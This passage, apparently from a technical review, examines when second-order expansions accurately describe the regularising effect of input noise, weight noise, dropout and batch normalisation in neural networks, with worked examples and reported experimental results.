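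The parameter count can also make the problem look worse than it is. If the joint loss depended on only 100 of the million directions, noise of σ = 0.003 would have a length of 0.03 in those directions, and the formula would be accurate to about 0.02%. Noise in the other directions would lengthen the perturbation without changing the loss.

### A checklist

Before relying on the second-order formula for an expected loss, it is worth checking the following.

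- The loss has a third derivative, and preferably a fourth, throughout the region that holds nearly all the perturbations.
- Beyond that region, the loss does not grow fast enough for rare draws to dominate the average.
- The curvature changes little over the distance that the noise covers. For one parameter and Gaussian noise, σ²|L⁽⁴⁾| should be much smaller than 4|L″|.
- The term ½ tr(HC) is not close to zero, whether from flatness or from positive and negative curvatures that cancel.
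- With ReLU or other kinks, either the noise is much smaller than the distance to the nearest kink, or the Hessian is that of the averaged loss and includes the contribution of the kinks.
- The noise has mean zero, or the expansion includes the terms for its mean.
- The third and fourth moments of the noise are finite. For a batch average with skewed noise, |κ₃L‴| should be much smaller than 3Bs²|L″|.
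- The total length of the perturbation, about √tr(C), is small compared with the distance over which the Hessian changes. If the loss ignores many directions, only the length in the remaining ones counts.

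## Noise added to inputs, weights and activations

Researchers who add noise on purpose choose its size and distribution, which makes the conditions above easier to check. The second-order formula expresses the average effect of this noise as a penalty added to the loss. Training with the penalty instead of the noise would produce the same network for a few simple models, but only roughly the same network in most cases.

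### Noisy inputs as a penalty

Adding fresh noise to an input each time a network trains on it makes individual examples harder to overfit. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the penalty that this noise introduces for squared error. Tikhonov regularisation keeps a fitted function smooth by penalising its derivatives.

Take a network with one input x, output f(x) and target t, and let the noise ξ on the input have mean zero and variance σ². Expanding the output gives

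f(x + ξ) − t ≈ (f − t) + f′ξ + ½f″ξ².

Squaring this and keeping terms up to ξ² gives

(f − t)² + 2(f − t)f′ξ + [f′² + (f − t)f″]ξ².

The middle term averages to zero. With the usual factor of ½ in front of the squared error, the expected loss is therefore

½(f − t)² + ½σ²[f′² + (f − t)f″].

With several inputs, we sum the bracket over all of them. The squared slope, f′², is never negative and penalises outputs that change sharply with the input. The residual term, (f − t)f″, is the error times the curvature of the output and can have either sign.

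An online copy of the paper prints an extra ½ in front of the residual term. The example f = x² with target 0 shows that this is wrong. Half the squared error is then ½x⁴, which noise raises by 3x²σ² to second order. The formula above gives ½σ²(4x² + 2x²) = 3x²σ², but with the extra ½ it would give 2.5x²σ².

The residual term leaves the penalty with no lower bound, so it is unsafe to minimise directly. Suppose that near a training input at x = 0 the output is t + a cos(kx), where t is the target. The second-order formula gives ½a²(1 − k²σ²), which falls without limit as k grows. The exact expected loss under Gaussian noise is ¼a²(1 + exp(−2k²σ²)), which never drops below ¼a². At kσ = 2 the formula gives −1.5a², while the exact value is about 0.25a². An optimiser using the formula would therefore keep increasing the curvature of the output at the training examples, making the approximation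 worse.

### Dropping the residual term

Bishop drops the residual term. Let m(x) be the mean target at input x. Without noise, the squared error is lowest when f equals m, and a small penalty moves the minimum by an amount of order σ². Averaging over the targets turns (f − t)f″ into (f − m)f″, which is of order σ² at the new minimum. Since the penalty has its own factor of σ², the whole term is of order σ⁴ there, no larger than the terms the expansion already discards. Individual errors f − t can be large, as long as they average to nearly zero at each x.

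Bishop concludes that, for small noise, training with noise gives the same network as minimising

½(f − t)² + ½σ²f′².

This step has a gap. The residual term is tiny at the minimum, but its slope there is large enough to affect where the minimum lies. If the output at x rises by a small amount δ, the squared error changes by (f − m)δ and the residual term by about ½σ²f″δ. These changes are of the same order because f − m is itself of order σ².

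For example, let the inputs cover a wide range evenly and let m(x) = x². When a network trained with noise receives x, the original input was x − ξ, so its best output is the average of (x − ξ)², which is x² + σ². Minimising the squared error with only the squared-slope penalty gives x² + 2σ², twice the correct shift. Restoring the residual term gives x² + σ². The misprint therefore does not affect Bishop's final penalty, but anyone who keeps the residual term and copies the extra ½ will get x² + 1.5σ².

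The argument proves that the two objectives have the same lowest value to order σ². They also have the same minimiser if m is a straight line, because then f″ is zero. In general, though, the squared-slope penalty smooths the function by a different amount than the noise does. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) likewise found that input noise produces penalties related to, but distinct from, those of ordinary regularisation.

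### Larger noise, scarce data and inflexible networks

How small the noise has to be depends on the network. In *Noise Injection*, Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) used the link between Gaussian noise and the heat equation to show that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally. As the cosine above illustrates, derivatives at the training inputs are not enough to judge the approximation.

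Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, carried the expansion to fourth order. For the squared error without the factor ½, one input and Gaussian noise, the next term is

σ⁴[¾f″² + f′f‴ + ¼(f − t)f⁽⁴⁾].

For squared error with Gaussian input noise ξ of variance σ², the fourth-order term includes a penalty on curvature, ¾σ⁴f″(x)², in addition to the squared-slope penalty from the second-order term. Rifai and colleagues give the coefficient as ¼ because they use σ⁴ for the mean of ξ⁴, which is 3σ⁴ for a Gaussian. When f(x) = x² and the target t is 0, the loss is x⁴, and its exact expected value under noise at x = 0 is 3σ⁴, which matches the result with ¾.

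Input noise alone penalises curvature with strength of order σ⁴, which is tiny when the noise is small. One way to penalise curvature more strongly is to add a squared-slope penalty with its own strength λ and evaluate the slope at a noisy input. Averaging f′(x + ξ)² over the noise gives f′² + σ²(f″² + f′f‴) to second order, so the curvature penalty has strength λσ², and λ can be large even if the noise is small.

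Their experiments also compare input noise with Bishop's squared-slope penalty, which is meant to replace it. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a plain network misclassified 1.82% of the test images. Noise reduced this to 1.33%, the penalty to 1.31%, and the two combined to 1.19%. On the smaller USPS digit dataset, noise and penalty tied at 4.85%. The penalty was therefore a good practical substitute for noise on these tasks, although equal error rates don't imply that the networks learned the same function.

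Bishop derived the result in the limit of large datasets, and noise has a different effect when there are few examples. *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, by Koistinen and Holmstrom, connects noisy training to kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the training targets, with more weight on nearby examples. For Gaussian noise and a sufficiently flexible network, this average is exactly the function that minimises the expected squared error.

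Suppose there are only two training examples, with target 0 at x = 0 and target 1 at x = 1. For σ = 0.1, the optimal output is 0.00005 at x = 0.4, 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 0.99995 at x = 0.6. The noise has flattened the function around each example and left a steep rise halfway between them. For σ = 0.5, the transition is gradual, with an output of 0.40 at x = 0.4, but the output at x = 0 is now 0.12 instead of 0. To smooth the function between examples, the noise must be comparable to the gaps between them, which may be too large for the expansion to be accurate.

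Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation*, used noise to regularise networks that predict a probability distribution instead of a single value. Without regularisation, such a network can put a narrow spike of probability on each training example. The second-order penalty discourages this because the logarithm of the density is sharply curved at a spike. They proved that the method converges to the solution that unlimited clean data would give, provided the noise shrinks as the dataset grows.

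The other assumption is that the network can reach m(x). If it can't, f − m doesn't shrink with σ, and the residual term is as large as the squared-slope term. Rifai and colleagues warn that if predictions are too high or too low on average, the residual term may reward very high curvature.

Many modern networks can fit every training example exactly, in many different ways. The residual term is zero for all of these fits, so it doesn't affect which of them small noise favours and can safely be dropped. The noise favours the fits with the smallest squared slopes at the training inputs.

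### Noise on the weights

The same algebra applies when the noise perturbs weights instead of inputs, with derivatives of the output taken with respect to the weights. Murray and Edwards expanded the cost function this way partly because arithmetic on analogue chips is inexact. In An's simulations, input noise improved generalisation on both a regression and a classification problem, but weight noise helped only with classification. Noise on the network's output didn't help. For squared error, the average of (f + ξ − t)² is (f − t)² + σ², so output noise only adds a constant to the loss, which doesn't change its minimum.

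Weight noise is just as useless in the simplest linear model. If the output is βx, noise on β adds σ²x² to the expected squared error, whatever β is. But suppose the model stores the same coefficient as a product of two weights, β = uv, and the noise perturbs both. The expected squared error is then

(uvx − t)² + σ²(u² + v²)x² + σ⁴x².

Many pairs u, v have the same product β, so training can minimise the penalty without changing β. For a given β, u² + v² is smallest when u and v have equal magnitude, where it equals 2|β|. The noise therefore penalises the absolute value of the coefficient. This is the lasso penalty, which tends to set unhelpful coefficients exactly to zero, while a penalty on β² only shrinks them.

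Orvieto and colleagues derive the lasso for a related model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares, u² − v². Unlike uv, this has nonzero second derivatives in the individual weights, so the residual term doesn't vanish automatically. They can drop that term only if the model is flexible enough to fit the data exactly. For a network with two layers of weights and no activation function, they obtain a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix. This favours predictions of low rank, which a network can compute through a few hidden directions. In all these cases, the form of the penalty depends on how the model is parametrised as well as on the functions it can represent.

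### Why width causes trouble

The last term in the formula for uv, σ⁴x², is the one that grows with width, as in the two-layer network above. Let f be the sum of uⱼvⱼ over h units, with the input equal to 1. Noise on all the weights adds

σ²Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²) + hσ⁴

to the expected squared error. If Σuⱼ² and Σvⱼ² are each near 1, σ = 0.05 and there are 5,000 hidden units, the second-order penalty is about 0.005, but the omitted term is 0.031.

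In this linear network the omitted term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't change which weights minimize the expected loss. But each training step uses a single draw of the noise instead of the expectation, and the products of noise in the two layers add a random error of standard deviation σ²√h to the output. In the example this is 0.18, compared with 0.07 from the terms that produce the useful penalty.

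Perturbing one layer at a time avoids these products. With M layers, the noise needs variance Mσ² to give the same penalty.

Orvieto and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters. Without added noise, it classified about 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding noise to one layer at a time raised this by 0.3 percentage points. Adding noise to all layers at once helped only when the noise was very small, and it reduced accuracy once σ exceeded 0.1. The linear calculation doesn't strictly apply to this network, which included batch normalisation and ReLU, but it does predict this kind of failure.

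Weight noise has recently found a use in fine-tuning language models without backpropagation, the usual procedure for calculating gradients, which needs a lot of memory. Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient from loss values alone. They perturb all the parameters by λu, where u is a random Gaussian vector, and multiply u by

[L(θ + λu) − L(θ − λu)]/(2λ).

On average, the zeroth-order gradient estimate equals the gradient of the expected loss under weight noise of size λ. To second order, that expected loss is L + ½λ² tr(H), so the method penalises curvature even though the noise is not added for that purpose. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) proves convergence to minima with a small Hessian trace, and in its experiments the estimated trace fell during fine-tuning of the language model RoBERTa.

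*Zero-Order Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to tune prompts, perturbing each of d parameters by +ε or −ε. Its convergence theorem requires ε to shrink at least as fast as 1/√d, which keeps the length of the perturbation, ε√d, from growing with the number of parameters.

### Dropout in linear regression

Dropout noise is hard to describe as small. With dropout probability p and q = 1 − p, dropout multiplies each unit by a gate that is 0 or 1/q and has variance p/q. At p = 0.5, a common setting, the standard deviation of the noise on a unit equals the magnitude of the unit's value.

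For linear regression this doesn't matter. Let the prediction be the sum of βⱼxⱼ over the features, and apply an independent gate to each feature. The prediction keeps its mean, and its variance is (p/q)Σxⱼ²βⱼ². The expected squared error is therefore

(y − β·x)² + (p/q)Σxⱼ²βⱼ²,

and this is exact for every p below 1, because the loss is quadratic in the prediction. To check it, take two features equal to 1, two weights equal to 1, target 2 and p = 0.5. The four on-off patterns give predictions of 0, 2, 2 and 4 with squared errors of 4, 0, 0 and 4. Their mean is 2, and the formula also gives 2.

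The penalty multiplies βⱼ² by p/q times the sum of the squared values of feature j over the data. This is ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, except that the weights of features with large values receive a heavier penalty. If we first rescale all features to have the same sum of squares, dropout and ridge regression are equivalent.

### Dropout in logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts a probability f = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from a score z = β·x. For a label y of 0 or 1, its loss is log(1 + eᶻ) − yz. Noise with mean zero leaves the average of yz unchanged, so the whole effect of dropout is to raise the average of log(1 + eᶻ). The labels play no part in it. The second derivative of log(1 + eᶻ) is f(1 − f), and the second-order formula gives the penalty

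½(p/q) f(1 − f) Σxⱼ²βⱼ².

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) gives this result. The factor f(1 − f) is largest at f = 0.5 and close to zero for confident predictions. A large weight on a feature therefore adds little to the penalty if the feature is usually zero and the model makes confident predictions whenever it is active. Ridge regression penalizes a large weight equally on any feature.

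To test this, Wager and colleagues simulated data with 50 informative features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative ones. On test examples with active informative features, dropout reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% for ridge-penalised logistic regression. Across all test examples, the gap narrowed to 55% versus 53% because most examples contained no signal.

Because the penalty does not depend on the labels, one can also estimate it from unlabelled data. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy rose from 87.1% with a ridge penalty to 88.7% with the quadratic dropout penalty, and to 89.2% when the penalty was estimated using unlabelled reviews as well.

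The quadratic approximation is too high when the model is undecided, as with Gaussian noise above, and too low when it is very confident. Both errors can be calculated exactly at p = 0.5. To see the overestimate, suppose two features contribute +a and −a to the score, so that z = 0 and f = 0.5. For a = 1, the true penalty is 0.217 and the approximation gives 0.25. For a = 3, the two values are 1.15 and 2.25.

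With a single feature, dropout either sets the score to zero or doubles it, and the error soon goes the other way.

| Score z without dropout | Predicted probability | True dropout penalty | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.229 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.299 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.340 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.347 | 0.002 |

At z = 10 the loss is almost linear, so its curvature there is close to zero. But half the time dropout sets the score to zero, where the model gives both classes equal probability and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. No derivative at z = 10 helps much in predicting this.

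The true penalty levels off at half of log 2, so it doesn't stop the weight from growing. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that the dropout penalty is not convex, although the full training objective is, and that dropout still allows a very large weight in some cases.

A real text classifier has thousands of features, so no single gate affects the score much. The noise in the score is then closer to Gaussian and usually smaller relative to the score. Wager and colleagues tracked the exact penalty and its second-order approximation while training on newsgroup posts with 22,000 features. The approximation was accurate for most of the training and became slightly less accurate at the end, when predictions were highly confident.

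### Dropout in deep networks

The expansion has the same form for a hidden layer with activations hⱼ, where dropout adds about ½(p/q)Σhⱼ² ∂²L/∂hⱼ² to the loss. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, split this second derivative much as Bishop did. They keep the part that combines the slopes of the network's output with the loss's curvature, and drop the part that contains the network's curvature, which can be negative.

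They also explain why an expansion might work for such large noise. The next layer adds up many activations, and independent errors partly cancel in the sum. With 1,000 activations of 1, weights of 1 and p = 0.5, the sum averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 32, or 3%. The cancellation helps much less when positive and negative contributions make the sum itself small.

For an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on the Penn Treebank text corpus, dropout with p = 0.5 in the hidden layers raised the average training loss by 0.053. The approximation missed 0.009 of this, or 17%. That is respectable for noise of this size, but the error is an average over the training set, so larger errors of opposite sign on individual examples may have cancelled.

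Even an exact formula for the expected loss would miss part of dropout's effect, because each training step uses one random set of gates, which makes the gradient noisy. Wei and colleagues separated the two effects by averaging the loss over k sets of gates for each example. This leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise in the gradient by k. On Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, validation results became clearly worse as k increased. Adding suitable noise to the gradient at k = 4 restored the performance of ordinary dropout.

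They then replaced dropout altogether and measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better.

| Training method on Penn Treebank | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | 112.0 |
| Second-order dropout penalty | 84.5 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |
| Second-order dropout penalty plus gradient noise | 73.0 |

The second-order penalty accounts for most of the improvement over the ridge penalty, and gradient noise accounts for the rest. The penalty's advantage depends on weighting the outputs by the curvature of the loss. When every output had the same weight instead, perplexity was 108.8, hardly better than with ridge.

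The contribution of gradient noise depends on the amount of data. On WikiText-103, a corpus about 50 times as large as WikiText-2, a Transformer reached a perplexity of 23.4 with ordinary dropout and 23.1 with either two or four sets of gates per example. Reducing the gradient noise therefore did not raise perplexity. With the second-order penalty alone, perplexity was 24.1, compared with 29.5 without regularisation.

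## Batch normalisation and small batches

Like dropout, batch normalisation makes a network's activations random. The noise comes from the other examples in the batch and grows as the batch shrinks, so the experimenter controls it only indirectly. In the second-order approximation, this noise acts as a penalty that falls as 1/B, where B is the batch size. For Gaussian activations, one can also calculate the exact effect and use it to find how small B can be before the penalty becomes inaccurate.

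### How batch normalisation makes activations random

A unit with weights w computes h = wᵀx from its input x. During training, batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean μ_B, divides by the batch standard deviation σ_B, and applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

u = γ(h − μ_B)/σ_B + β.

Suppose a batch has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the value 7 becomes 1.34. If the same example is in a batch with 5, 9 and 11, the mean is 8 and the value 7 becomes −0.45, so the later layers receive a different number even though the example and the weights are the same.

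After training, the network normalises with estimates of the population mean μ_P and standard deviation σ_P, usually running averages collected during training, so that a prediction does not depend on the other inputs in the batch. The Taylor expansion is around this deterministic network.

Three abbreviations simplify the algebra. Let z = (h − μ_P)/σ_P be the activation after normalising with population statistics, m = (μ_B − μ_P)/σ_P the error in the batch mean, and r = σ_B/σ_P the ratio of the two standard deviations. The unit's output is γz + β without noise and γ(z − m)/r + β with it, so the perturbation is

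ξ = γ[(z − m)/r − z].

### From batch noise to a penalty on γ

*Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (Luo et al.) starts from a loss of the form A(u) − yu, where y is the target. Half the squared error has this form, up to a constant, with A(u) = ½u², and the logistic loss does with A(u) = log(1 + eᵘ).

They treat m and r as random numbers independent of the example. m has mean 0 and variance 1/B, from the usual variance of a batch mean. They give r a mean of 1 and a variance of (ρ + 2)/(4B), where ρ is the excess kurtosis of h. The excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian and positive for distributions with heavier tails. The factor of 4 arises because the relative variance of σ_B² is about (ρ + 2)/B, and taking a square root halves small relative deviations, which divides their variance by four.

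Since r appears in a denominator, a second expansion is necessary:

1/r ≈ 1 − (r − 1) + (r − 1)².

The linear term averages to zero and the squared term does not, so 1/r is above 1 on average and the perturbation has a nonzero mean, γz(ρ + 2)/(4B). Its mean square is γ²[z²(ρ + 2)/(4B) + 1/B], plus terms of order 1/B². Putting both into the second-order formula gives an expected loss of

L + (A′ − y)γz(ρ + 2)/(4B) + ½A″γ²[z²(ρ + 2)/(4B) + 1/B].

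Luo and colleagues drop the middle term because A′ − y is the prediction error, which averages to zero at each input if the model predicts correctly on average. Bishop dropped the residual term for the same reason. Averaging the rest over the data leaves the loss with population statistics plus a penalty ζγ², where

ζ = [(ρ + 2)/(8B)] × mean of A″z² + [1/(2B)] × mean of A″.

The first part of ζ comes from the batch standard deviation and the second from the batch mean. When the loss is half the squared error and the activations are Gaussian, the two parts are 1/(4B) and 1/(2B), so the penalty is 3γ²/(4B), which halves when the batch size B doubles.

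For a ReLU unit, Luo and colleagues choose A so that A′ is softplus, the smooth version of ReLU. A″ is then the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which is close to 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. Units that are often active therefore receive a larger penalty, as do units with heavy-tailed activations.

The derivation relies on several assumptions:

- The batch mean and standard deviation are Gaussian, and independent of each other and of the example.
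- Units in the same layer are independent. If they are correlated, their batch means are too, and tr(HC) contains cross terms that the penalty omits.
- Softplus can stand in for ReLU, which avoids the kink.
- Terms of order 1/B² are negligible.
- The term with the prediction error averages to zero.

The deep-network version has the same form, but it applies to one layer at a time and replaces A″ with the second derivative of the whole network's loss with respect to the unit's output. That derivative can be negative, and the penalty then decreases as γ grows. Luo and colleagues argue that this is not a concern near a minimum of the training loss.

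### How well the penalty matches training

In the simplest test, a linear student was trained to imitate a linear teacher with 4,096 inputs and noisy outputs. The student divided by the batch standard deviation without subtracting the batch mean. For squared error without a factor of ½, the predicted penalty is γ²/(2B). When the number of examples is close to the number of inputs, a student without normalisation fits the noise and makes very large errors on new data. Batch normalisation with batches of 32 prevented this, and the student's errors matched those of a student trained with the penalty instead of batch normalisation.

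A ReLU student, for which the predicted penalty is half as large, also had similar errors whether it was trained with batch normalisation or with the penalty. The text gives the batch size for this experiment as 16, but the figure caption gives 32. The discrepancy matters a little because the approximation is noticeably worse at 16.

The tests of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 are less direct. Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 reduced validation accuracy, as one would expect if batch noise were a useful regulariser. A network that used population statistics from 10,000 training images did better than one with ordinary batch normalisation once the penalty on γ was added. When Luo and colleagues put batch normalisation in one layer at a time, the learned γ² grew with the batch size, which fits a penalty that falls as 1/B. However, they report that holding the strength of the penalty constant during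 training hardly helped at large batch sizes. They used dropout instead, which recovered much of the accuracy lost at a batch size of 1,024.

### Exact averages for Gaussian activations

None of these tests used a batch size below 16. At smaller sizes, the expansion of 1/r is the most doubtful step, because r can come close to zero when the activations in a batch happen to be nearly equal.

If the activations are Gaussian, r has a known distribution. The quantity Br² is chi-squared with B − 1 degrees of freedom, meaning that it has the distribution of a sum of B − 1 squared standard Gaussians. The approximation takes the mean of (1/r − 1)² to be 1/(2B), and the exact value is

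B/(B − 3) + 1 − √(2B) Γ((B − 2)/2)/Γ((B − 1)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. An appendix by Luo and colleagues contains this expression. The separate formula they print for the mean of 1/σ_B² lacks a factor of ½, but their final expression includes it.

| Batch size | Approximation, 1/(2B) | Exact mean of (1/r − 1)² | Exact value divided by approximation |
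|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0039 | 0.0042 | 1.07 |
| 32 | 0.0156 | 0.0206 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 0.0313 | 0.0542 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.193 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.81 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.167 | infinite | – |

For large B, the exact expression expands to 1/(2B) + 4.44/B² + …, and the approximation keeps only the first term. Below a batch size of 9, the second term is larger than the first.

The infinity comes from values of r near zero. A chi-squared variable v with k degrees of freedom has a probability density proportional to v to the power k/2 − 1 near zero. The mean of 1/v therefore contains the integral of v to the power k/2 − 2, which is finite near zero only if k is greater than 2, in which case the mean is 1/(k − 2). Since r² is distributed as v/B with k = B − 1, the mean of 1/r² is B/(B − 3), which is finite only for batches of four or more. At B = 2, even the mean of 1/r is infinite. The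 noise in the batch mean has the same problem because the unit also divides it by r. Its contribution is exactly 1/(B − 3), while the approximation gives 1/B.

In practice, software avoids dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the batch variance before taking the square root. *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Kosson, Fan and Jaggi, 2023) gives the default in the PyTorch library as 0.00001. If the population variance is 1, this constant makes the mean of (1/r − 1)² finite at every batch size. At B = 4 it only reduces the mean from 1.81 to 1.78. The mean is about 12 at B = 3 and about 550 at B = 2. Raising the constant to 0.001 reduces the mean at B = 2 to about 46, so at the smallest batch sizes this constant, chosen for numerical safety, determines the size of the noise.

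Assuming that σ_B is Gaussian also means that 1/σ_B and 1/σ_B² have no finite mean at any batch size, because a Gaussian has positive density at zero. This is true even at B = 32, where zero is eight standard deviations below the mean and the chance of a draw below it is less than one in a thousand trillion. The derivation gives a sensible answer only because it replaces 1/r with a polynomial before averaging. It therefore uses only the Gaussian's mean and variance, which are nearly right for large B, and not its tail.

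### Each example belongs to its own batch

These exact values still assume that m and r are independent of the example, but in batch normalisation the example's activation is one of the B values that determine them. An activation far from the others pulls the batch mean towards itself and increases the batch standard deviation, and both effects bring its normalised value closer to zero.

This limits the size of the output. Let d be an example's deviation from the batch mean. All the deviations sum to zero, so the other B − 1 sum to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so it is at least d²/(B − 1). Adding d² and dividing by B shows that the batch variance is also at least d²/(B − 1), so |d|/σ_B is at most √(B − 1). Summers and Dinneen (2019) give this bound in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* and point out that it doesn't apply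 at inference, when the network uses population statistics.

In a batch of two, the normalised values are always +1 and −1, whatever the activations were. The layer passes on which of the two is larger and nothing about the difference between them. Learning in the layers below stops as well, since a small change in either activation leaves the output unchanged. One can check this with the gradient formula in *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* by Yan, Wan and colleagues (2020). Let a and b be the gradients of the loss with respect to the outputs +1 and −1. The gradient that reaches the first activation is proportional to

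a − (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2 = 0.

(The small constant in the variance makes it slightly different from zero.)

The limit on the output also removes the infinity. For an example outside the batch, normalising with a tiny r produces an enormous value. For the examples inside the batch, r is tiny only when their own deviations are tiny too, and the division merely brings them back to ordinary size. If we average over the examples in the batch, the squared difference between the deviation before and after dividing by r is

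(1/r − 1)² × r² = (1 − r)².

For Gaussian activations, the mean of (1 − r)² is 0.0161 at a batch size of B = 32, 0.070 at 8, 0.154 at 4 and 0.372 at 2. The approximation 1/(2B) gives 0.0156, 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.25, so at B = 4 it is too low by about 19%, rather than by a factor of 14. Almost all of the failure in the table above comes from the assumption of independence, which is false for small batches.

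Exclusive batch normalisation makes the assumption true by normalising each example with statistics from only the rest of its batch. This removes the limit on the output. Kosson and colleagues found that training with it could become unstable with fewer than 32 examples per group, which they attribute to standard deviations that happen to be close to zero. With larger groups, training was stable and accuracy improved slightly. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) also leaves each example out of its own statistics, to simplify a theoretical analysis, and shows that the difference from ordinary batch normalisation becomes negligible as the batch grows.

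At moderate batch sizes the difference is small on average but can be large for unusual activations. For example, an activation three standard deviations above the population mean has a normalised value of 3 at inference. When it belongs to a training batch of 32, its normalised value is about 2.7 on average. If the batch statistics were independent of it, the average would be 3.12.

### The right loss but the wrong scale

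One can also solve a complete training problem exactly. Let the target be z itself and the model γ times the batch-normalised activation, with half the squared error as the loss. Within any batch, the normalised activations have a mean square of exactly 1, and their products with the targets average r. The expected loss is therefore

½(1 − 2γE[r] + γ²),

and the best scale is γ = E[r], the average ratio of the batch standard deviation to the population one. For Gaussian activations and a batch of 32, this is 0.976.

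At γ = 1 the network would have zero loss without noise, so the expected loss of 0.0237 is entirely due to noise. The penalty 3γ²/(4B) approximates it closely, giving 0.0234. But minimising ½(1 − γ)² plus the penalty gives γ = 0.955, which overstates the shrinkage of γ by nearly a factor of two.

Part of the error comes from dropping the term that contains the prediction error, which moves the minimum, as it did in Bishop's analysis of noisy inputs. Because each example is part of its own batch, its average displacement also changes at order 1/B, so this error shrinks no faster than the penalty as the batch grows.

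### Why convolutional networks can use smaller batches

The calculations so far apply to fully connected layers, where each example contributes one activation per unit. A convolutional network applies the same unit at every position of an image, and batch normalisation computes the unit's mean and standard deviation over all positions in all images of the batch. A batch of two images can therefore supply hundreds or thousands of values for each unit.

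Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, split the noise into the same random shift and random scale as above, but replaced B with n, the number of images times the number of positions. They compared the predictions with the noise in a trained convolutional network. The noise variance fell in proportion to the number of images, as predicted. It fell less regularly with the number of positions, because the formula treats positions as independent, but nearby positions in an image have similar activations.

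Their measurements show the effect of this correlation. In a network trained with batches of 32, the standard deviation of the scale noise ranged from 0.02 to 0.071 across layers. With n independent Gaussian values it would be about 1/√(2n), so the layer with the least noise behaved as if it had about 1,250 independent values per batch, and the layer with the most as if it had about 100, or only about three per image.

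Kosson and colleagues model the correlation by splitting an activation's variance into a part between images and a part within them. Averaging over positions reduces only the second part. Suppose a layer has 49 positions and 20% of the variance is between images. Each image then contributes as much information about the mean as 4.6 independent values, and a batch of two contributes about nine. If all the variance is between images, the extra positions don't help, and the layer behaves like a fully connected one.

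### Accuracy at batch sizes from 32 to 2

*Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) compares batch normalisation with group normalisation, the method it introduces, which takes the mean and standard deviation over groups of features within a single image and so has no batch noise. Wu and He trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, with different numbers of images per processor. For batch normalisation, each processor calculated its own batch statistics.

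| Images per processor | Validation error with batch normalisation | Validation error with group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| 16 | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 8 | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 24.1% |

The table shows that training did not diverge at a batch size of 2, although Luo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that it does. An error of 34.7% is much worse than 23.6%, but a network that had failed to train would be wrong about 99.9% of the time. Yan and colleagues found almost the same error at this batch size, 35.2%, and *Batch Group Normalization* (2020) reports 33.5%.

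Wu and He changed the number of images used for each gradient and for the batch statistics together, so we can't separate gradient noise from batch-normalisation noise using their table alone. Yan and colleagues kept 32 images per processor for the gradient and split them into groups of two only for normalisation. The error was still 35.2%, so normalisation must have caused nearly all of the damage. *Batch Renormalization* (2017) reports the same kind of experiment on another network, with groups of four for normalisation and each gradient averaged over 1,600 images. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.2%.

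### Noise in training or a mismatch afterwards?

Small batches can do harm by making training noisy and by training the later layers on activations that differ from those the network produces with population statistics. The second-order formula applies to the noise, since it compares the average loss with noise to the loss without it.

Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, separated the two by changing only how they evaluated trained networks. For ResNet-50 with a normalisation batch of 2, the usual running averages gave a validation error of 35.5%. Recalculating the population statistics after training reduced it to 32.0%. Evaluating with statistics from random batches of two, as in training, lowered it by about another 6.5 percentage points, to within three points of a network trained with a normal batch size. Most of the extra error at a batch size of 2 therefore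 came from the mismatch between training and evaluation statistics.

This does not fit well with the penalty on γ. With a convex loss the penalty is positive, so the network should do better on its training data once the noise is gone. Shekhovtsov and Flach found this at a batch size of 32, where switching a trained network to population statistics reduced its training loss by about a factor of ten. At a batch size of 2, Wu and Johnson found that removing the noise made the network worse. They measured classification error on new images rather than training loss, so the comparison is not exact, but a small positive correction to the noiseless network's loss clearly describes this case poorly. Training has adapted the weights to the noisy activations, and the noiseless network is no longer close to a minimum.

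Evaluating with random batches is rarely acceptable, because the prediction for one image then depends on the others in its batch. It is better to switch to fixed population statistics for the last part of training. When Wu and Johnson did this for the final 20 of 100 passes through the data, the error at a normalisation batch size of 2 was 25.2%.

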